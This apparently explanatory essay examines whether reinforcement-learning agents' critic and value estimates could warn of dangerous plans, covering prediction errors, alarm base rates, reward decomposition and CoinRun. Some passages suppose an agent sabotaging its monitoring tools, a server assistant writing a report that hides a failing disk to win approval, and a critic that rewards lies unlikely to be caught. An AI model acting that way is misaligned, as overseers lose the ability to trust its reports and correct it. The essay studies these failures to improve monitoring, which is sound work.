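# Watching an agent's value estimates for signs of dangerous plans

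## What a critic computes and what a useful warning requires

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer system, called an agent, to make a series of decisions. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that rates what has just happened. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in total. The part of the agent that chooses actions is the policy, or actor. Many agents also contain a critic, a learned part that estimates how much reward is still to come. Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that actor-critic methods usually use the critic's estimate as a baseline, which helps the policy learn more steadily because the rewards from any single attempt are noisy.

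A critic outputs a number, which a person can read even when the rest of the agent's computation is unintelligible. If an agent were about to carry out a plan that would end badly for people, and nobody could read the plan, someone watching the critic might still see a sign of trouble in time to step in. Whether such a sign would appear, and whether anyone could tell it from ordinary changes in the scores, depends on exactly what the critic computes.

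### Reward, value and prediction error

The critic's number is a value estimate. The value of a situation s is the sum of rewards that the agent can expect if it starts from s and keeps following its policy, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

Here E is the average over all chance outcomes, and r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly a reward loses weight the later it arrives. Murphy shows its effect on a row of five squares with a reward at one end. At γ = 0, only a move straight onto the goal has any value. At γ = 1, every move has the same value because the agent can always reach the goal eventually, so the values don't help it choose. At γ = 0.9, the shorter route has a higher value.

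Value is easy to confuse with reward, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists this confusion first among practical pitfalls. An agent's value estimate is a forecast of the reward it will receive later. The agent learns this forecast from past experience, and it can be wrong. For example, a quiet chess move earns no reward when the program plays it, but it may have a high value because a win tends to follow.

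Take γ = 0.9 and an agent that stands three steps away from a reward of 10, with nothing to collect on the way. The value of its situation is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.29. One step further on the value is 8.1, then 9, then 10. The prediction error compares each forecast with what follows it:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward that has just arrived and s′ is the new situation. If the first step goes as forecast, δ = 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 − 7.29 = 0. If no reward arrives and the critic values the new situation at only 4, then δ = 0 + 0.9 × 4 − 7.29 = −3.69. Things have turned out worse than the critic forecast. Training uses the same quantity, which researchers also call the temporal-difference error: after each step the learning rule moves V(s) a little way towards r + γV(s′), so that the errors shrink with experience.

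For a monitor, the prediction error is a better guide than changes in the value estimate alone. When the agent in the example collects its reward of 10 and has nothing more to gain, its value estimate drops from 10 to 0. An alarm triggered by steep drops would therefore go off every time the agent succeeded. The prediction error at that step is 10 + 0 − 10 = 0, which is correct because nothing unexpected has happened.

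### How a planning agent chooses

Some agents choose actions directly from the policy. Others use a world model, a learned component that predicts the results of the agent's actions. From here on, a "model-based agent" is one that predicts the results of plans with its world model and scores them with its critic. The planner is the procedure that proposes and compares those plans. Researchers say that such an agent "imagines" the future, meaning only that it computes the predicted results of actions it has not taken.

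The best-known case is MuZero, a game-playing agent from DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). MuZero first turns the board or screen into a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. For a candidate action, the world model predicts a reward and a new hidden state. Another network reads that hidden state and produces a value estimate and suggestions for what to try next. The planner repeats this along many branching lines of play, 800 times per move in the board games and 50 times per move in the Atari games, and combines the predicted rewards and value estimates. It then picks an action according to how often the search returned to it.

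An observer could read the predicted reward and the value estimate at every imagined step of this process, because both are explicit numbers. In the board games they run from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. But Schrittwieser and colleagues say that the hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached". Training requires it only to support accurate predictions of reward, value and policy, not to resemble a board. So the observer may learn that one line of play scores 0.9 and another 0.2 without knowing what happens in either.

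Agents that control robots and simulated bodies work in much the same way. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) tested one such agent, *TD-MPC2*, on 104 control tasks. Its planner draws 512 candidate sequences of actions, each three steps long. It scores each sequence by adding the predicted rewards to the critic's discounted estimate of everything that comes after the third step. It shifts its sampling towards the better candidates and, after six rounds of this, carries out one action and starts again. It never turns an imagined state back into a picture. Planners of this type are still in use. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) also scores action sequences with a hidden-state world model and a value network at the end.

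Designers can make a world model less opaque. DreamerV3, another widely used agent, has a world model that can reconstruct the original observations, according to *DiffDreamer* (2026), a paper on drone control. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a similar decoder to MuZero and trained it on two board games and three Atari games. The decoder drew the boards well for familiar positions but did worse on positions unlike those in recent training. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, it failed to reproduce the ball.

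One of their results bears directly on the case for watching scores. In Gomoku, where five stones in a row win, MuZero's search often ran on past the end of the game into positions that could not legally exist. The decoded boards for these positions were a blur. The value estimates stayed accurate for about ten steps beyond the end, still giving the win to the side that had won. A critic can therefore carry usable information where an attempt to picture the plan fails. I would not lean on this too hard,

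 since it comes from a single board game. Across all five games the errors in value generally grew with the number of imagined steps, and they were larger for unfamiliar positions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a reason to expect this: nothing in training on values alone keeps a world model accurate once the policy drifts away from its earlier behaviour.

### What the scores could show

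The simplest signal is the level of the value estimate. A high score means that the critic predicts a lot of reward based on past experience, which is unremarkable by itself because the planner picks the highest-scoring plan it can find. A score far above any reward the task should give is more notable. If a task gives a reward of at most 10 and the critic values a plan at 40, either the agent has found a source of reward that its designers overlooked or the critic's estimate is wrong. A low score on the chosen plan means that the planner found nothing better, so either the agent is in a bad position or the critic's estimate is too low.

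A sudden change in an agent's value estimate may mean that the agent has discovered an opportunity or a blunder. With an agent like MuZero, an observer can look for such changes before the agent acts. The agent predicts a reward and a value for each imagined step, so the observer can compute prediction errors along the imagined plan and find the step where the forecast suddenly changes. The errors don't reveal what happens at that step.

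When an agent has several critics, the spread of their value estimates is also informative. TD-MPC2 trains five critics, and Hansen and colleagues describe a variant of its planner that lowers the scores of plans on which the critics disagree, because wide disagreement suggests that a plan is out of distribution (unlike the situations in the training data). Agreement is weaker evidence, because critics trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

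The last reading is the prediction error, the difference between the critic's forecast and what then happens. A single large error may be bad luck, but a long run of errors in one direction suggests that the critic no longer fits its environment. This reading is the most reliable because it checks the critic against actual outcomes, but it also comes latest, only after the agent has acted.

### Success, failure and harm

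All these readings concern reward. A warning could be that the agent expects to succeed, that it expects to fail, or that its plan would harm people. The value estimate bears directly on success and failure, but it reflects harm only to the extent that harm affects the reward or what the critic has learned to treat as reward.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 for a parcel delivered three steps from now. One route is clear and the other would take the robot over somebody's foot. If the reward counts only parcels, the critic gives both routes a value of 7.29. If the designers subtract 5 for an injury at the moment of delivery, and the critic has learned this, the value of the harmful route falls to about 3.65 and the planner takes the clear one. This creates a difficulty for a monitor. When the critic's estimates properly account for harm, the planner tends to discard a harmful plan if it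 has a decent alternative, so the harmful plans that are carried out are mostly those where harm lowered the estimate too little, didn't affect it, or raised it.

An agent whose goal is harmful gives a high score to the plan that achieves it. Murphy retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an agent rewarded for making paper clips, which turns the world into a paper clip factory because the reward leaves out obvious limits. A critic that had learned that reward perfectly would rate the plan as excellent. The reward can differ from what people want, and *My AGI Threat Model* adds that the learned values can also differ from the reward. For example, a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying may fit the same training record. A critic that has learned the penalty for getting caught will give a well-hidden lie a good score.

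An ordinary critic's single total does not distinguish a good aim from a bad one. An alarm on low scores would catch a struggling agent but miss a capable agent with a bad aim. An alarm on high scores would catch that capable agent, along with every agent that is doing its job well. Designers can try to address this with component values, which are separate estimates for each kind of reward, or with a safety critic, which learns to predict failure or harm instead of task reward.

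### Judging an alarm

A score that correlates with danger may still make a poor alarm. The detection rate is the share of dangerous plans that set off the alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless plans that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives the example of calling everything with a large red nose a clown, which finds all the clowns but also Rudolph the reindeer. Lead time is the interval between the alarm and the last moment when someone could prevent the harm. The level and spread of the scores for an imagined plan are available before the first action, whereas a prediction error from the real world is available only after at least one step.

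The base rate, the share of all plans that are dangerous, is what people most often forget. Suppose that 1 plan in 10,000 is dangerous, and that an alarm has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Out of a million plans, 100 are dangerous and the alarm catches 90 of them. Of the 999,900 harmless plans it flags 1%, or 9,999. That makes 10,089 alarms, of which 90 are real: about 0.9%, or fewer than 1 in 100. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, states the general rule, here with π for the base rate, D for the detection rate and F for the false alarm rate:

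share of alarms that are real = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Catching more of the dangerous plans hardly makes the alarms more reliable. Even if the detector caught all 100, less than 1% of its alarms would be real. Reducing false alarms helps much more. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about 8% of alarms are real, and at 0.01%, nearly half are. Axelsson reached the same conclusion about detecting computer break-ins at a site that logs a million records a day, about twenty of them left by intruders. Even with perfect detection, the false alarm rate had to be 1 in 100,000 for two in three alarms to be real. Axelsson worried that the person on duty would soon learn to ignore an alarm that was mostly wrong.

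The usefulness of an alarm that is right 1 time in 100 depends on the second check. In the example, the alarm reduces a million plans to about ten thousand and keeps nine-tenths of the dangerous ones. That is a fair first filter if the second check takes little effort, but it is unworkable if an engineer has to spend an afternoon on each plan.

A detector of hijacked language model agents can score well on a standard test and still raise mostly false alerts. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it ranks a random attacked case above a random harmless one about 88% of the time. When attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of them, the detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If attacks made up 0.1% of cases, only 1 alert in 250 would be real. At the 2% rate,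 11.7% of alerts were real when all the harmless cases were ordinary, but only 3.9% were real when all the harmless cases were hard to tell from attacks. For a monitor of value estimates, the hard cases would include bold, unusual plans that are legitimate.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends setting the threshold from harmless activity alone, because deployers have plenty of it and this fixes the false alarm rate however rare misuse is. The paper also notes that if some share of harmless cases already gets the highest possible score, any alarm on high scores must flag at least that share, whatever the threshold. A critic for a board game could easily have this problem, because its value estimates cluster near +1 in every game that is going well.

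## The proposal to read an agent's motives from its critic

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (2021) that a critic's score could reveal "essentially nothing" about why an agent favours a plan. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system with abilities as broad as a person's.) Byrnes uses "thought" for anything that such an agent evaluates, whether an idea, a plan or a strategy for solving problems.

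Suppose an engineer knows that an agent is considering a change to how it reasons. The change may be a step towards sabotaging the engineer's monitoring tools, or an improvement the engineer would welcome. The critic gives a high value in either case, because the agent takes up a thought only when it scores higher than the alternatives. The engineer can still study the thought by other means, such as checking what it connects to in the world model and when it was active before, but the score adds nothing to that study. The score also doesn't distinguish what the agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means to something else, since both just have a higher or lower value.

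"Essentially nothing" is right about motives and too strong about everything else, since a value estimate still bears on whether a plan will succeed.

### A separate value for each kind of reward

Byrnes's remedy starts from the fact that reward is usually a sum of different things. People find it rewarding to eat when hungry and to learn that someone they admire likes them. The designers of an advanced agent might reward it for predicting speech correctly, for following yesterday's command and for following last week's. Normally a program adds these rewards up before the critic receives them, so the critic learns only about the total.

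Byrnes would pass each kind of reward to the critic separately and give the critic one output for each. These outputs are component values. Each one learns by the same rule as an ordinary value estimate, from its own prediction error. For a task reward and an approval reward the two errors are:

δ_task = r_task + γV_task(s′) − V_task(s)

δ_approval = r_approval + γV_approval(s′) − V_approval(s)

To compare thoughts, the agent adds up the component values of each one and picks the thought with the highest total. The policy learns from the sum of the prediction errors, as before. In principle the agent's behaviour does not change, but the components of each total can now be read separately.

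The parts add up correctly because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) proves this for any reward that is a weighted sum of components. Each component may be a complicated function of the situation, so the condition is less restrictive than it looks.

Suppose an assistant looks after a company's servers. It earns task reward when the servers run well and approval reward when a manager rates its work highly. It is weighing a plan to replace a failing disk, which the manager will barely notice, against a plan to write a polished report on the servers, which will please the manager but do little for the servers themselves.

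| Plan | Task value | Approval value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the disk | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Write the report | 1 | 7 | 8 |

An ordinary critic scores both plans at 8. If the critic gives a separate value for each component, an observer can see that the assistant favours one plan for the work and the other for the praise, without understanding anything else about the plans.

Splitting the value estimate also makes prediction errors more informative. Suppose the task value is 7 and the approval value is 1 when the assistant sets out to replace the disk, and both are 4 after one step, before any reward has arrived. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, the task error is 4 − 7 = −3 and the approval error is 4 − 1 = +3. The total stays at 8, so an ordinary critic's error is zero. Only the component errors show that the plan has shifted from doing the job to pleasing the manager.

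Byrnes's second reason for the split was that it gives designers more control. If they remove one kind of reward from an ordinary agent, the critic keeps predicting it for some time, because temporal-difference learning corrects the forecast backwards from the end of an episode, roughly one step per episode. With component values, designers can simply leave the unwanted component out of the sum. Without approval, the disk scores 7 and the report scores 1, and the planner changes its choice immediately. The policy would keep proposing approval-seeking plans for a while because of its earlier training, but they would score badly. Byrnes also suggested rules other than addition, such as scoring each plan by its lowest component, so that the agent acts only on plans that do well on every component. Under that rule, both of the assistant's plans score 1, and a plan that scores 4 on both components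 would beat them.

A changed sum is easy to overinterpret because the component values are forecasts for the agent's current policy. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that changing the weights does not reveal what to expect once the policy has retrained under the new weights.

Byrnes guessed that all this would add only a few per cent to the computing, since 20 outputs instead of one add little to a large network, and that accuracy might even improve. The experiments support the guess only in part. When MacGlashan and colleagues split the critic of a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, in the obvious way, the agents did clearly worse across eight control tasks. This was partly because soft actor-critic guards against overestimation by training two critics and using the lower estimate. Taking the lower estimate separately for each component made the totals too low, so the researchers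 took all the components from whichever critic had the lower total. They also added a method that stops the components' training signals from conflicting. With both changes, the split agents slightly outperformed the originals overall.

### Two ways to earn the same approval

The assistant's third option is to write a report that conceals the failing disk. If the manager believes the report, the task value is 1 and the approval value is 7, the same as for the honest report. The components separate praise from work, but they do not separate earned praise from praise obtained by deceit, because the reward that trained them did not distinguish between the two.

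Designers could add an honesty component, with a penalty of 10 whenever somebody catches the assistant in a lie. Suppose that people catch 1 in 20 lies like the one in the false report. If the critic has learned accurately, it gives the report an honesty value of 0.05 × −10 = −0.5, while a clumsy lie that people always catch gets −10. The plan that most needs a warning therefore has an honesty value close to that of a truthful plan. The honesty component has the same ambiguity between lying and getting caught as the single total, but its name is more reassuring.

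### Thought assessors and monitoring-only heads

Byrnes later included the idea in a broader account of how an AGI modelled on the human brain might be built and controlled, where he calls the component values thought assessors. Each assessor learns to predict one fixed thing about the current thought, such as whether it will lead to a sweet taste or, in a machine, whether it involves anybody getting hurt. It learns in hindsight, from a later signal that shows whether the prediction was right.

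Byrnes calls what an observer learns from these answers "ersatz interpretability", an inferior substitute for the real thing. Real interpretability would let the observer look into any part of a trained network and understand what it does and why. With thought assessors, the observer gets answers only to the questions that designers chose in advance.

The proposal is attractive because nobody has to understand the agent's thoughts to use it. Suppose an agent has picked up an odd habit of reasoning that helps it brainstorm, which helps it prove theorems, which helps it debug programs, which earns task reward. A person who looked at the habit alone might not see its purpose. But temporal-difference learning carries each kind of reward back along the chain separately, so the habit ends up with a high value for task reward and low values for the other kinds. Byrnes claims that this works however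 long the chain is, which is mathematically correct when the estimates are accurate. However, the observer learns only which reward the habit has tended to lead to, and an agent can pursue a respectable reward by means that hurt people.

Some assessors could be monitoring-only heads, which are outputs that learn to predict something for observers and play no part in choosing actions. Byrnes suggested, half joking about the number, 30,000 of them, one for every word in the dictionary, each estimating whether the current thought relates to its word. Programmers would use them for testing and monitoring. Any agent with a critic could have such heads, whether or not it resembles a brain. They also avoid one problem with the scores a planner uses, which is that a planner searching for high scores tends to find the critic's mistakes (see "How planning and training can make value estimates misleading").

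Training a head to detect something like deception is harder than adding one. One option is to show the agent videos labelled to show where one person deceives another. The head then learns to recognise deception between other people, not the agent's own intention to deceive. Byrnes calls this the first-person problem and does not claim to have solved it. The alternative is to let the agent act and label what it does, but that is risky in itself and brings back the confusion between lying and getting caught.

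### Signs that the scores have stopped making sense

Even a well-trained assessor will meet plans unlike anything in its training, where its answer may mean very little. Byrnes calls these edge cases and proposes four signs by which a simple monitoring program might notice them:

- An assessor that outputs a range of likely answers, and not just one number, gives an unusually wide range.
- Assessors that normally rise and fall together diverge in a new way.
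- The prediction error flips between positive and negative as the agent attends to different aspects of the same plan, as when a person feels torn.
- The world model settles on a state that it rates as very improbable, which suggests that it has no good account of the situation.

In the server example, a plan that raised the approval value to 40 while the honesty value swung between −10 and 0 would trigger at least two of these signs. People can check for the signs without knowing what the plan is. But all of the signs concern the agent's uncertainty, so a confident agent with a harmful aim in a familiar setting might not show any. Plans that are merely new would also trigger them. An agent that invents things will constantly have thoughts far from its training data, so the false alarm rate could be high. Byrnes offers the signs as plausible candidates and doesn't measure how often they would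 be right.

Byrnes is cautiously optimistic about detecting edge cases but has no good answer for what to do after detecting one. The monitor could lower the suspect plan's score so that the agent drops it. But an agent that drops every unfamiliar plan may get nothing done, and its programmers would then be tempted to reduce its caution until it got something done. Alternatively, the monitor could halt the agent and send its internal activations to people, who would judge the plan. They would have to read the agent's thoughts from those activations, and the scores were attractive because people lack that ability.

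The deeper doubt is whether anyone could rely on an assessor's prediction that a plan will almost certainly not violate human norms if the plan came from an agent much more capable than today's. Byrnes answers that this is essentially the problem of inner alignment, which is getting an agent's learned values to match the reward its designers set up. An assessor is one of those learned values, so if training has failed to instil the right ones, the assessors are wrong in the same places and can't provide reliable reassurance. Byrnes also worries that the assessors are a small, foggy and distorted window onto an enormous world model. This modest estimate of his own proposal fits its original aim, which was to make the reward system less than totally useless for interpretability.

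### Whether preferences sit in the critic at all

Seth Herd, who had worked on computational models of the brain, argued in *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023) that human values may be much the same thing as value estimates in reinforcement learning (RL). Herd concluded that a critic could offer a clear readout of an agent's goals, as a priority between 0 and 1 for pursuing whatever the agent is currently considering.

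Herd's evidence comes from the brain's dopamine system. When a red light always comes on three seconds before a hungry mouse gets food, the mouse's dopamine response moves from the food to the light. When the light predicts food only half the time, the response to it is about half as large. Prediction errors in a trained critic behave the same way. Herd extends the account from lights and food to abstract ideas such as freedom, but acknowledges that no direct data exist on how the system handles complex, abstract thought.

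If the account is right, people could edit an agent's goals as well as read them. They would prompt the agent to think about helping people, then strengthen the connections from the active concepts to the critic so that the critic assigned them the highest possible value. Herd notes that people would still have to decode or deliberately evoke the concepts that feed the critic, decide what they wanted the agent to value, and guard against its values shifting later.

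The first of these limits matters most here. Herd's readout would show how strongly an agent will pursue something that an observer can already identify. In Byrnes's sabotage example, however, the observer sees a high score without knowing what it is for. Herd's proposal is therefore more useful for checking a known goal than for warning of an unknown one.

A commenter on Herd's essay raised a more basic objection. Heroin would strongly excite the commenter's reward system, but it would be wrong to say that the commenter prefers heroin. A person's aversion to it comes from a lifetime of learning, which the commenter located in the actor, or policy. Anyone who studied the reward circuitry alone would wrongly conclude that this person valued heroin.

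Herd replied that the critic reacts to imagined outcomes as well as to actual rewards. When people consider taking heroin, they also imagine addiction, withdrawal and a life of stealing for the next dose, and the critic scores those outcomes very low. Their decision reflects a rough sum of the good and the bad. The prospect of the drug would dominate the decision of someone who never thought about the consequences.

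Part of the disagreement comes from confusing reward with value. Heroin would produce a large reward if a person took it, but the critic's current estimate for taking it depends on what that person has experienced. Byrnes gives the example of someone who has never tried cocaine, who may know that it would feel intense and still find the thought of taking it neutral, because the learned estimate depends far more on experience than on reading. The objection is therefore strong against inferring an agent's preferences from its reward function, but weaker against inferring them from its critic.

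Herd agreed that the actor controls much of behaviour, and that when people act out of habit the critic may come into play only after the action is complete, or not at all. But Herd held that the critic still controls behaviour indirectly, because it trained the actor, except where that training generalises wrongly. Those errors are the dangerous cases for a monitor. An agent acting from habit can do something harmful before any value estimate reflects it, and the policy and critic can learn different things from the same training, as they did in the game CoinRun, which the next section describes. The exchange also shows that a plan's score depends on which consequences the agent has worked out, so bad results beyond the point where the agent stopped imagining will not lower the score.

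Byrnes and Herd both assume that people know roughly what a critic's output stands for. According to an argument published on the forum LessWrong in January 2026, people do not know this. Researchers are a long way from being able to inspect a critic's network and see which features of a plan raise its value estimate, so for now they have to predict what a critic is likely to learn. They base this prediction on the tendency of training to favour functions that forecast reward well and, among those that do so about equally well, functions that are simple for a network to represent.

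The argument applies this to a chatbot whose critic learns from human ratings. The critic can draw on a world model that contains beliefs about the facts and about what the user believes. It could learn one of two rules. The first marks down answers that conflict with the world model's beliefs about the facts, and the second marks down answers that conflict with what the user believes. The rules are about equally complex, but raters sometimes reward falsehoods they believe and punish truths they don't. The second rule therefore predicts their ratings better, so training should favour it.

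Designers may name a component value "honesty" and train it on ratings of honesty, but it may learn something closer to "the user will not object". The name describes the reward that trained the component, and finding out what the component responds to takes experiments.

### What separate values have revealed in working systems

Byrnes at first found no close precedent, but readers soon pointed out several. Researchers had been splitting value estimates for years, mostly to speed up learning or to find faults in agents.

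Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split an agent's value estimates into components to explain why it prefers one action to another. They subtract the component values of the rejected action from those of the chosen one. For the disk and the report, that gives +6 for task and −6 for approval. When there are many components, they look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, so a person has only a few numbers to read.

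The most important result concerns how the components learn. An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture, trained each component as if the agent would from then on pursue that component's reward alone. The sum of their estimates can therefore count rewards from futures that cannot all happen. In a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure, the agent reached the square next to the treasure and then kept walking into a wall until time ran out. The component estimates showed that the critic predicted both the treasure and some gold for walking into the wall, because the gold component was trained as if the agent would fetch the gold next. Taking the treasure would end the game, leaving no chance to collect the gold.

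Juozapaitis and colleagues corrected this by first finding the action with the best total and then updating every component on the assumption that the agent will take that action. They proved that the components converge to the correct values when the problem is small enough for a table to hold every value. In the grid world, the corrected components ended up almost exactly right, while the older method's components stayed far off. A monitor that displays component values could be using either method, but only the corrected components describe what the agent is going to do.

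The same researchers examined agents that land a simulated spacecraft. The older method produced an agent that crashed on purpose, in that it preferred doing nothing to firing an engine that could have saved it. Its value components predicted lower fuel use and smaller penalties for speed and instability, since a quick crash ends all further penalties. A total value alone would not have revealed this explanation. But the researchers looked for it because they already knew that the agent crashed, and they did not test whether the pattern could have predicted crashes.

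Agents trained with the corrected method landed safely, but their components showed that the penalty for crashing had hardly any effect on their choices, even close to the ground. Those choices depended almost entirely on small extra rewards for low speed and nearness to the landing pad, which designers include to guide learning. The right behaviour therefore came from rewards for things that merely accompany a safe landing, though someone watching would have assumed that the agents were avoiding a crash. This is the sort of discovery that Byrnes hoped for.

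MacGlashan and colleagues, most of them at Sony AI, turned the method into a tool for debugging agents during design. They noticed that a component's size can be misleading, because a large task value that is the same for every available action has no bearing on the choice. Their influence metric therefore measures how far the agent's preferred action would shift if one component were missing. If the server assistant had a security component worth 20 under both of its plans, security would make up 20 of the 28 points in each total but have no influence.

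In one of the researchers' examples, influence came close to working as a warning. A simulated two-legged robot crosses rough ground, with rewards for moving forward and a penalty for falling. On the run the researchers plotted, forward progress dominated the robot's decisions except at two points. At one, the robot was about to fall into a pit, and the falling component dominated until it regained its balance. At the other, the robot was stuck, and the falling component dominated because the robot preferred standing still to falling over. The falling component's influence therefore rose when the robot was in trouble, but the trouble affected only the robot, the example covers a single run, and the researchers reported no detection rate or false alarm rate.

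MacGlashan and colleagues also found errors in the critics' estimates. In the spacecraft task, the simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it pays the landing reward. Nothing the agent observes changes during the wait, so the critic had no information about how close the reward was, and its landing estimate stayed flat. Adding an input that counted the time since the craft had stopped moving largely fixed this. The estimate for the crash component often drifted above zero, although that component can only be zero or negative. Juozapaitis and colleagues had found the same kind of impossible value in their older-style agents and traced it to the procedure that adjusts the network during training. A monitor can use impossible signs to detect a faulty critic without knowing the agent's plan, but the signs disappear when the components are added into one total. MacGlashan and colleagues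 warn that value estimates represent "an agent's beliefs, not ground truth". They expect the method to help developers catch problematic behaviour before deployment, but they did not test this.

Other researchers have trained predictions that have no connection to the agent's own reward. In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) gave a robot many independent learners called demons. Each demon learns a general value function, a value estimate with four parts that designers can set: the policy it assumes, the quantity it adds up at each step, the condition that ends the count, and a final amount added at the end. For example, a demon can predict how long a game will last if the quantity is 1 for every move and the count ends when the game is over.

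One demon on the robot predicted how many time steps it would take to reach an obstacle if the robot drove straight ahead. The count ended when the front sensor passed a set level. Another demon predicted how many steps the robot would need to stop. The researchers noted that such questions could be useful for safety. Both demons learned accurate answers, and the stopping demon adjusted when the researchers moved the robot from carpet to a stand that held its wheels in the air, and then to a wooden floor. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012) reports that a robot learned thousands of predictions in real time.

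A monitor could use predictions like these. If the robot needs 40 steps to stop and will reach the wall in 30, something should intervene, whatever the robot's reason for driving at the wall. Sutton and colleagues suggested such uses but did not build an alarm. Their questions are also much easier to answer than "is this deceptive?", because a sensor reading settles each one.

OpenAI ran monitoring heads on a far more complex agent, OpenAI Five, which played the world champions of the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the heads, which were small networks added to find out what the agent intended. They used the agent's internal memory to predict whether the team would win, how each hero would rank in wealth at the end, and whether a given hero would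 soon help destroy a given enemy building.

Training used 30-second pieces of the game, most of which do not contain the final result. For those pieces, the head's training target was its own prediction at the end of the piece, much as a critic learns from its next value estimate. OpenAI kept the training signal for the building and wealth predictions from reaching the rest of the agent, so that these heads could learn to read the agent's memory without changing it. The win prediction did affect the main network very slightly, which the paper attributes to "historical reasons".

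In the first game against the champions, the predictions closely followed the agent's apparent plans. When two heroes attacked a tower, their predictions for that tower rose, then fell back to zero after human players chased them off. Half a minute later, minor computer-controlled units destroyed the tower without the heroes, so the predictions about the heroes' part in it were correct. All five heroes attacked another tower, but most of them left to pursue opponents just before it fell, and their predictions dropped. The win estimate fell after about 5 minutes, when the team lost several heroes in quick succession, and was 95% after about 18 minutes.

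This is good evidence that separate heads can track what an agent is about to do, but it comes from a close look at one game, with no count of how often the heads were wrong. The building figures are not true probabilities, because training discounts events by how far off they are. Some heads were also not monitoring-only, because their predictions influenced what the system did. A script used the wealth prediction to decide which hero should buy shared items, and another program used the win prediction to choose heroes before a match. The game also had no harmful outcomes for the heads to predict.

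Recent work has made component values easier to obtain and more detailed. MacGlashan and colleagues could split a reward only where its designers had written it in parts. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to read a reward function's code and rewrite it as named components. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) further divides each component by how many steps ahead the agent is expected to receive it. With those figures, a monitor could distinguish a penalty expected on the next step from one expected in fifty steps, which matters for lead time.

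Most of this work explains or steers agents rather than warning of dangerous plans. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested with 124 people whether displays such as reward-component bars help non-experts understand an agent, but not whether they help anyone spot a dangerous plan. *Strategy Masking* (2025) multiplies each component by a weight that users can change during or after training, with a negative weight for behaviour they want to discourage. This is close to the control that Byrnes had in mind. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (Ide, Someya and colleagues, 2026) uses tactical components to rate the actions of human footballers in 95 Japanese league matches, so it has no artificial agent to monitor.

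*Energy-Efficient Risk-Constrained Adaptive Semantic Communications Under Uncertain Adversarial Threats* (2026) describes the recent design that comes closest to providing a warning, a controller for a communications network. Its critic has four outputs, one for saving energy and three for costs. One of the costs is tail risk, the danger of rare but severe failures. The controller uses the tail-risk estimate in training to learn to keep that risk down, and an operator could in principle watch the same estimate while the network runs. This would give warning of garbled messages, because that is the failure the designers chose to measure.

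## A platform-game agent whose critic was read and found wrong

Two groups of researchers ran experiments on agents that play the video game CoinRun to find out what the agents' critics respond to. In 2020, Jacob Hilton and four colleagues traced an agent's value estimate back to the objects on its screen and found that coins raised it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues moved the coin and found that the agent ran past it and that the value estimate did not respond to it.

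CoinRun is a side-scrolling platform game. The player starts at the left of a level, jumps over chasms with lava at the bottom, dodges enemies and stationary buzzsaws, and tries to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. A program generates each level from scratch, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes. In the ordinary game, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

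Hilton's agent received one small image at a time and had no memory of earlier ones. A single network processed the image and produced ten outputs, one for the value estimate and nine for the policy's choice of action. An agent like this does no planning and picks each action from the policy's outputs without using the value estimate, which matters only during training. The policy and critic therefore share most of their computation, but their outputs can still be inconsistent.

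The coin is the only reward, so if it counts as 1, the value estimate is the probability that the agent will reach it, discounted for the wait. Both groups set the discount factor γ to 0.999, so a coin the agent is certain to reach in 51 steps has a value of 0.999⁵¹, or about 0.95. An estimate of 0.95 could mean certain success in 51 steps, or a coin very close by with a 1 in 20 chance of failure.

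### Tracing the value estimate to objects

Hilton and colleagues used an attribution method called integrated gradients. They treated the critic as two stages. The first turns an image x into the activations A(x) of a middle layer, and the second, F, turns those activations into a value estimate. They scaled the activations up from zero to their actual levels and measured along the way how sensitive the estimate was to each one. The attribution of activation i is its actual level times its average sensitivity:

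attributionᵢ = Aᵢ(x) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂aᵢ at αA(x)) dα

The attributions add up to V(x) − F(0), the difference between the estimate and its value when the whole layer is set to zero. For example, if an estimate is 0.10 above that baseline, the attributions might be +0.15 for a coin and −0.05 for an enemy.

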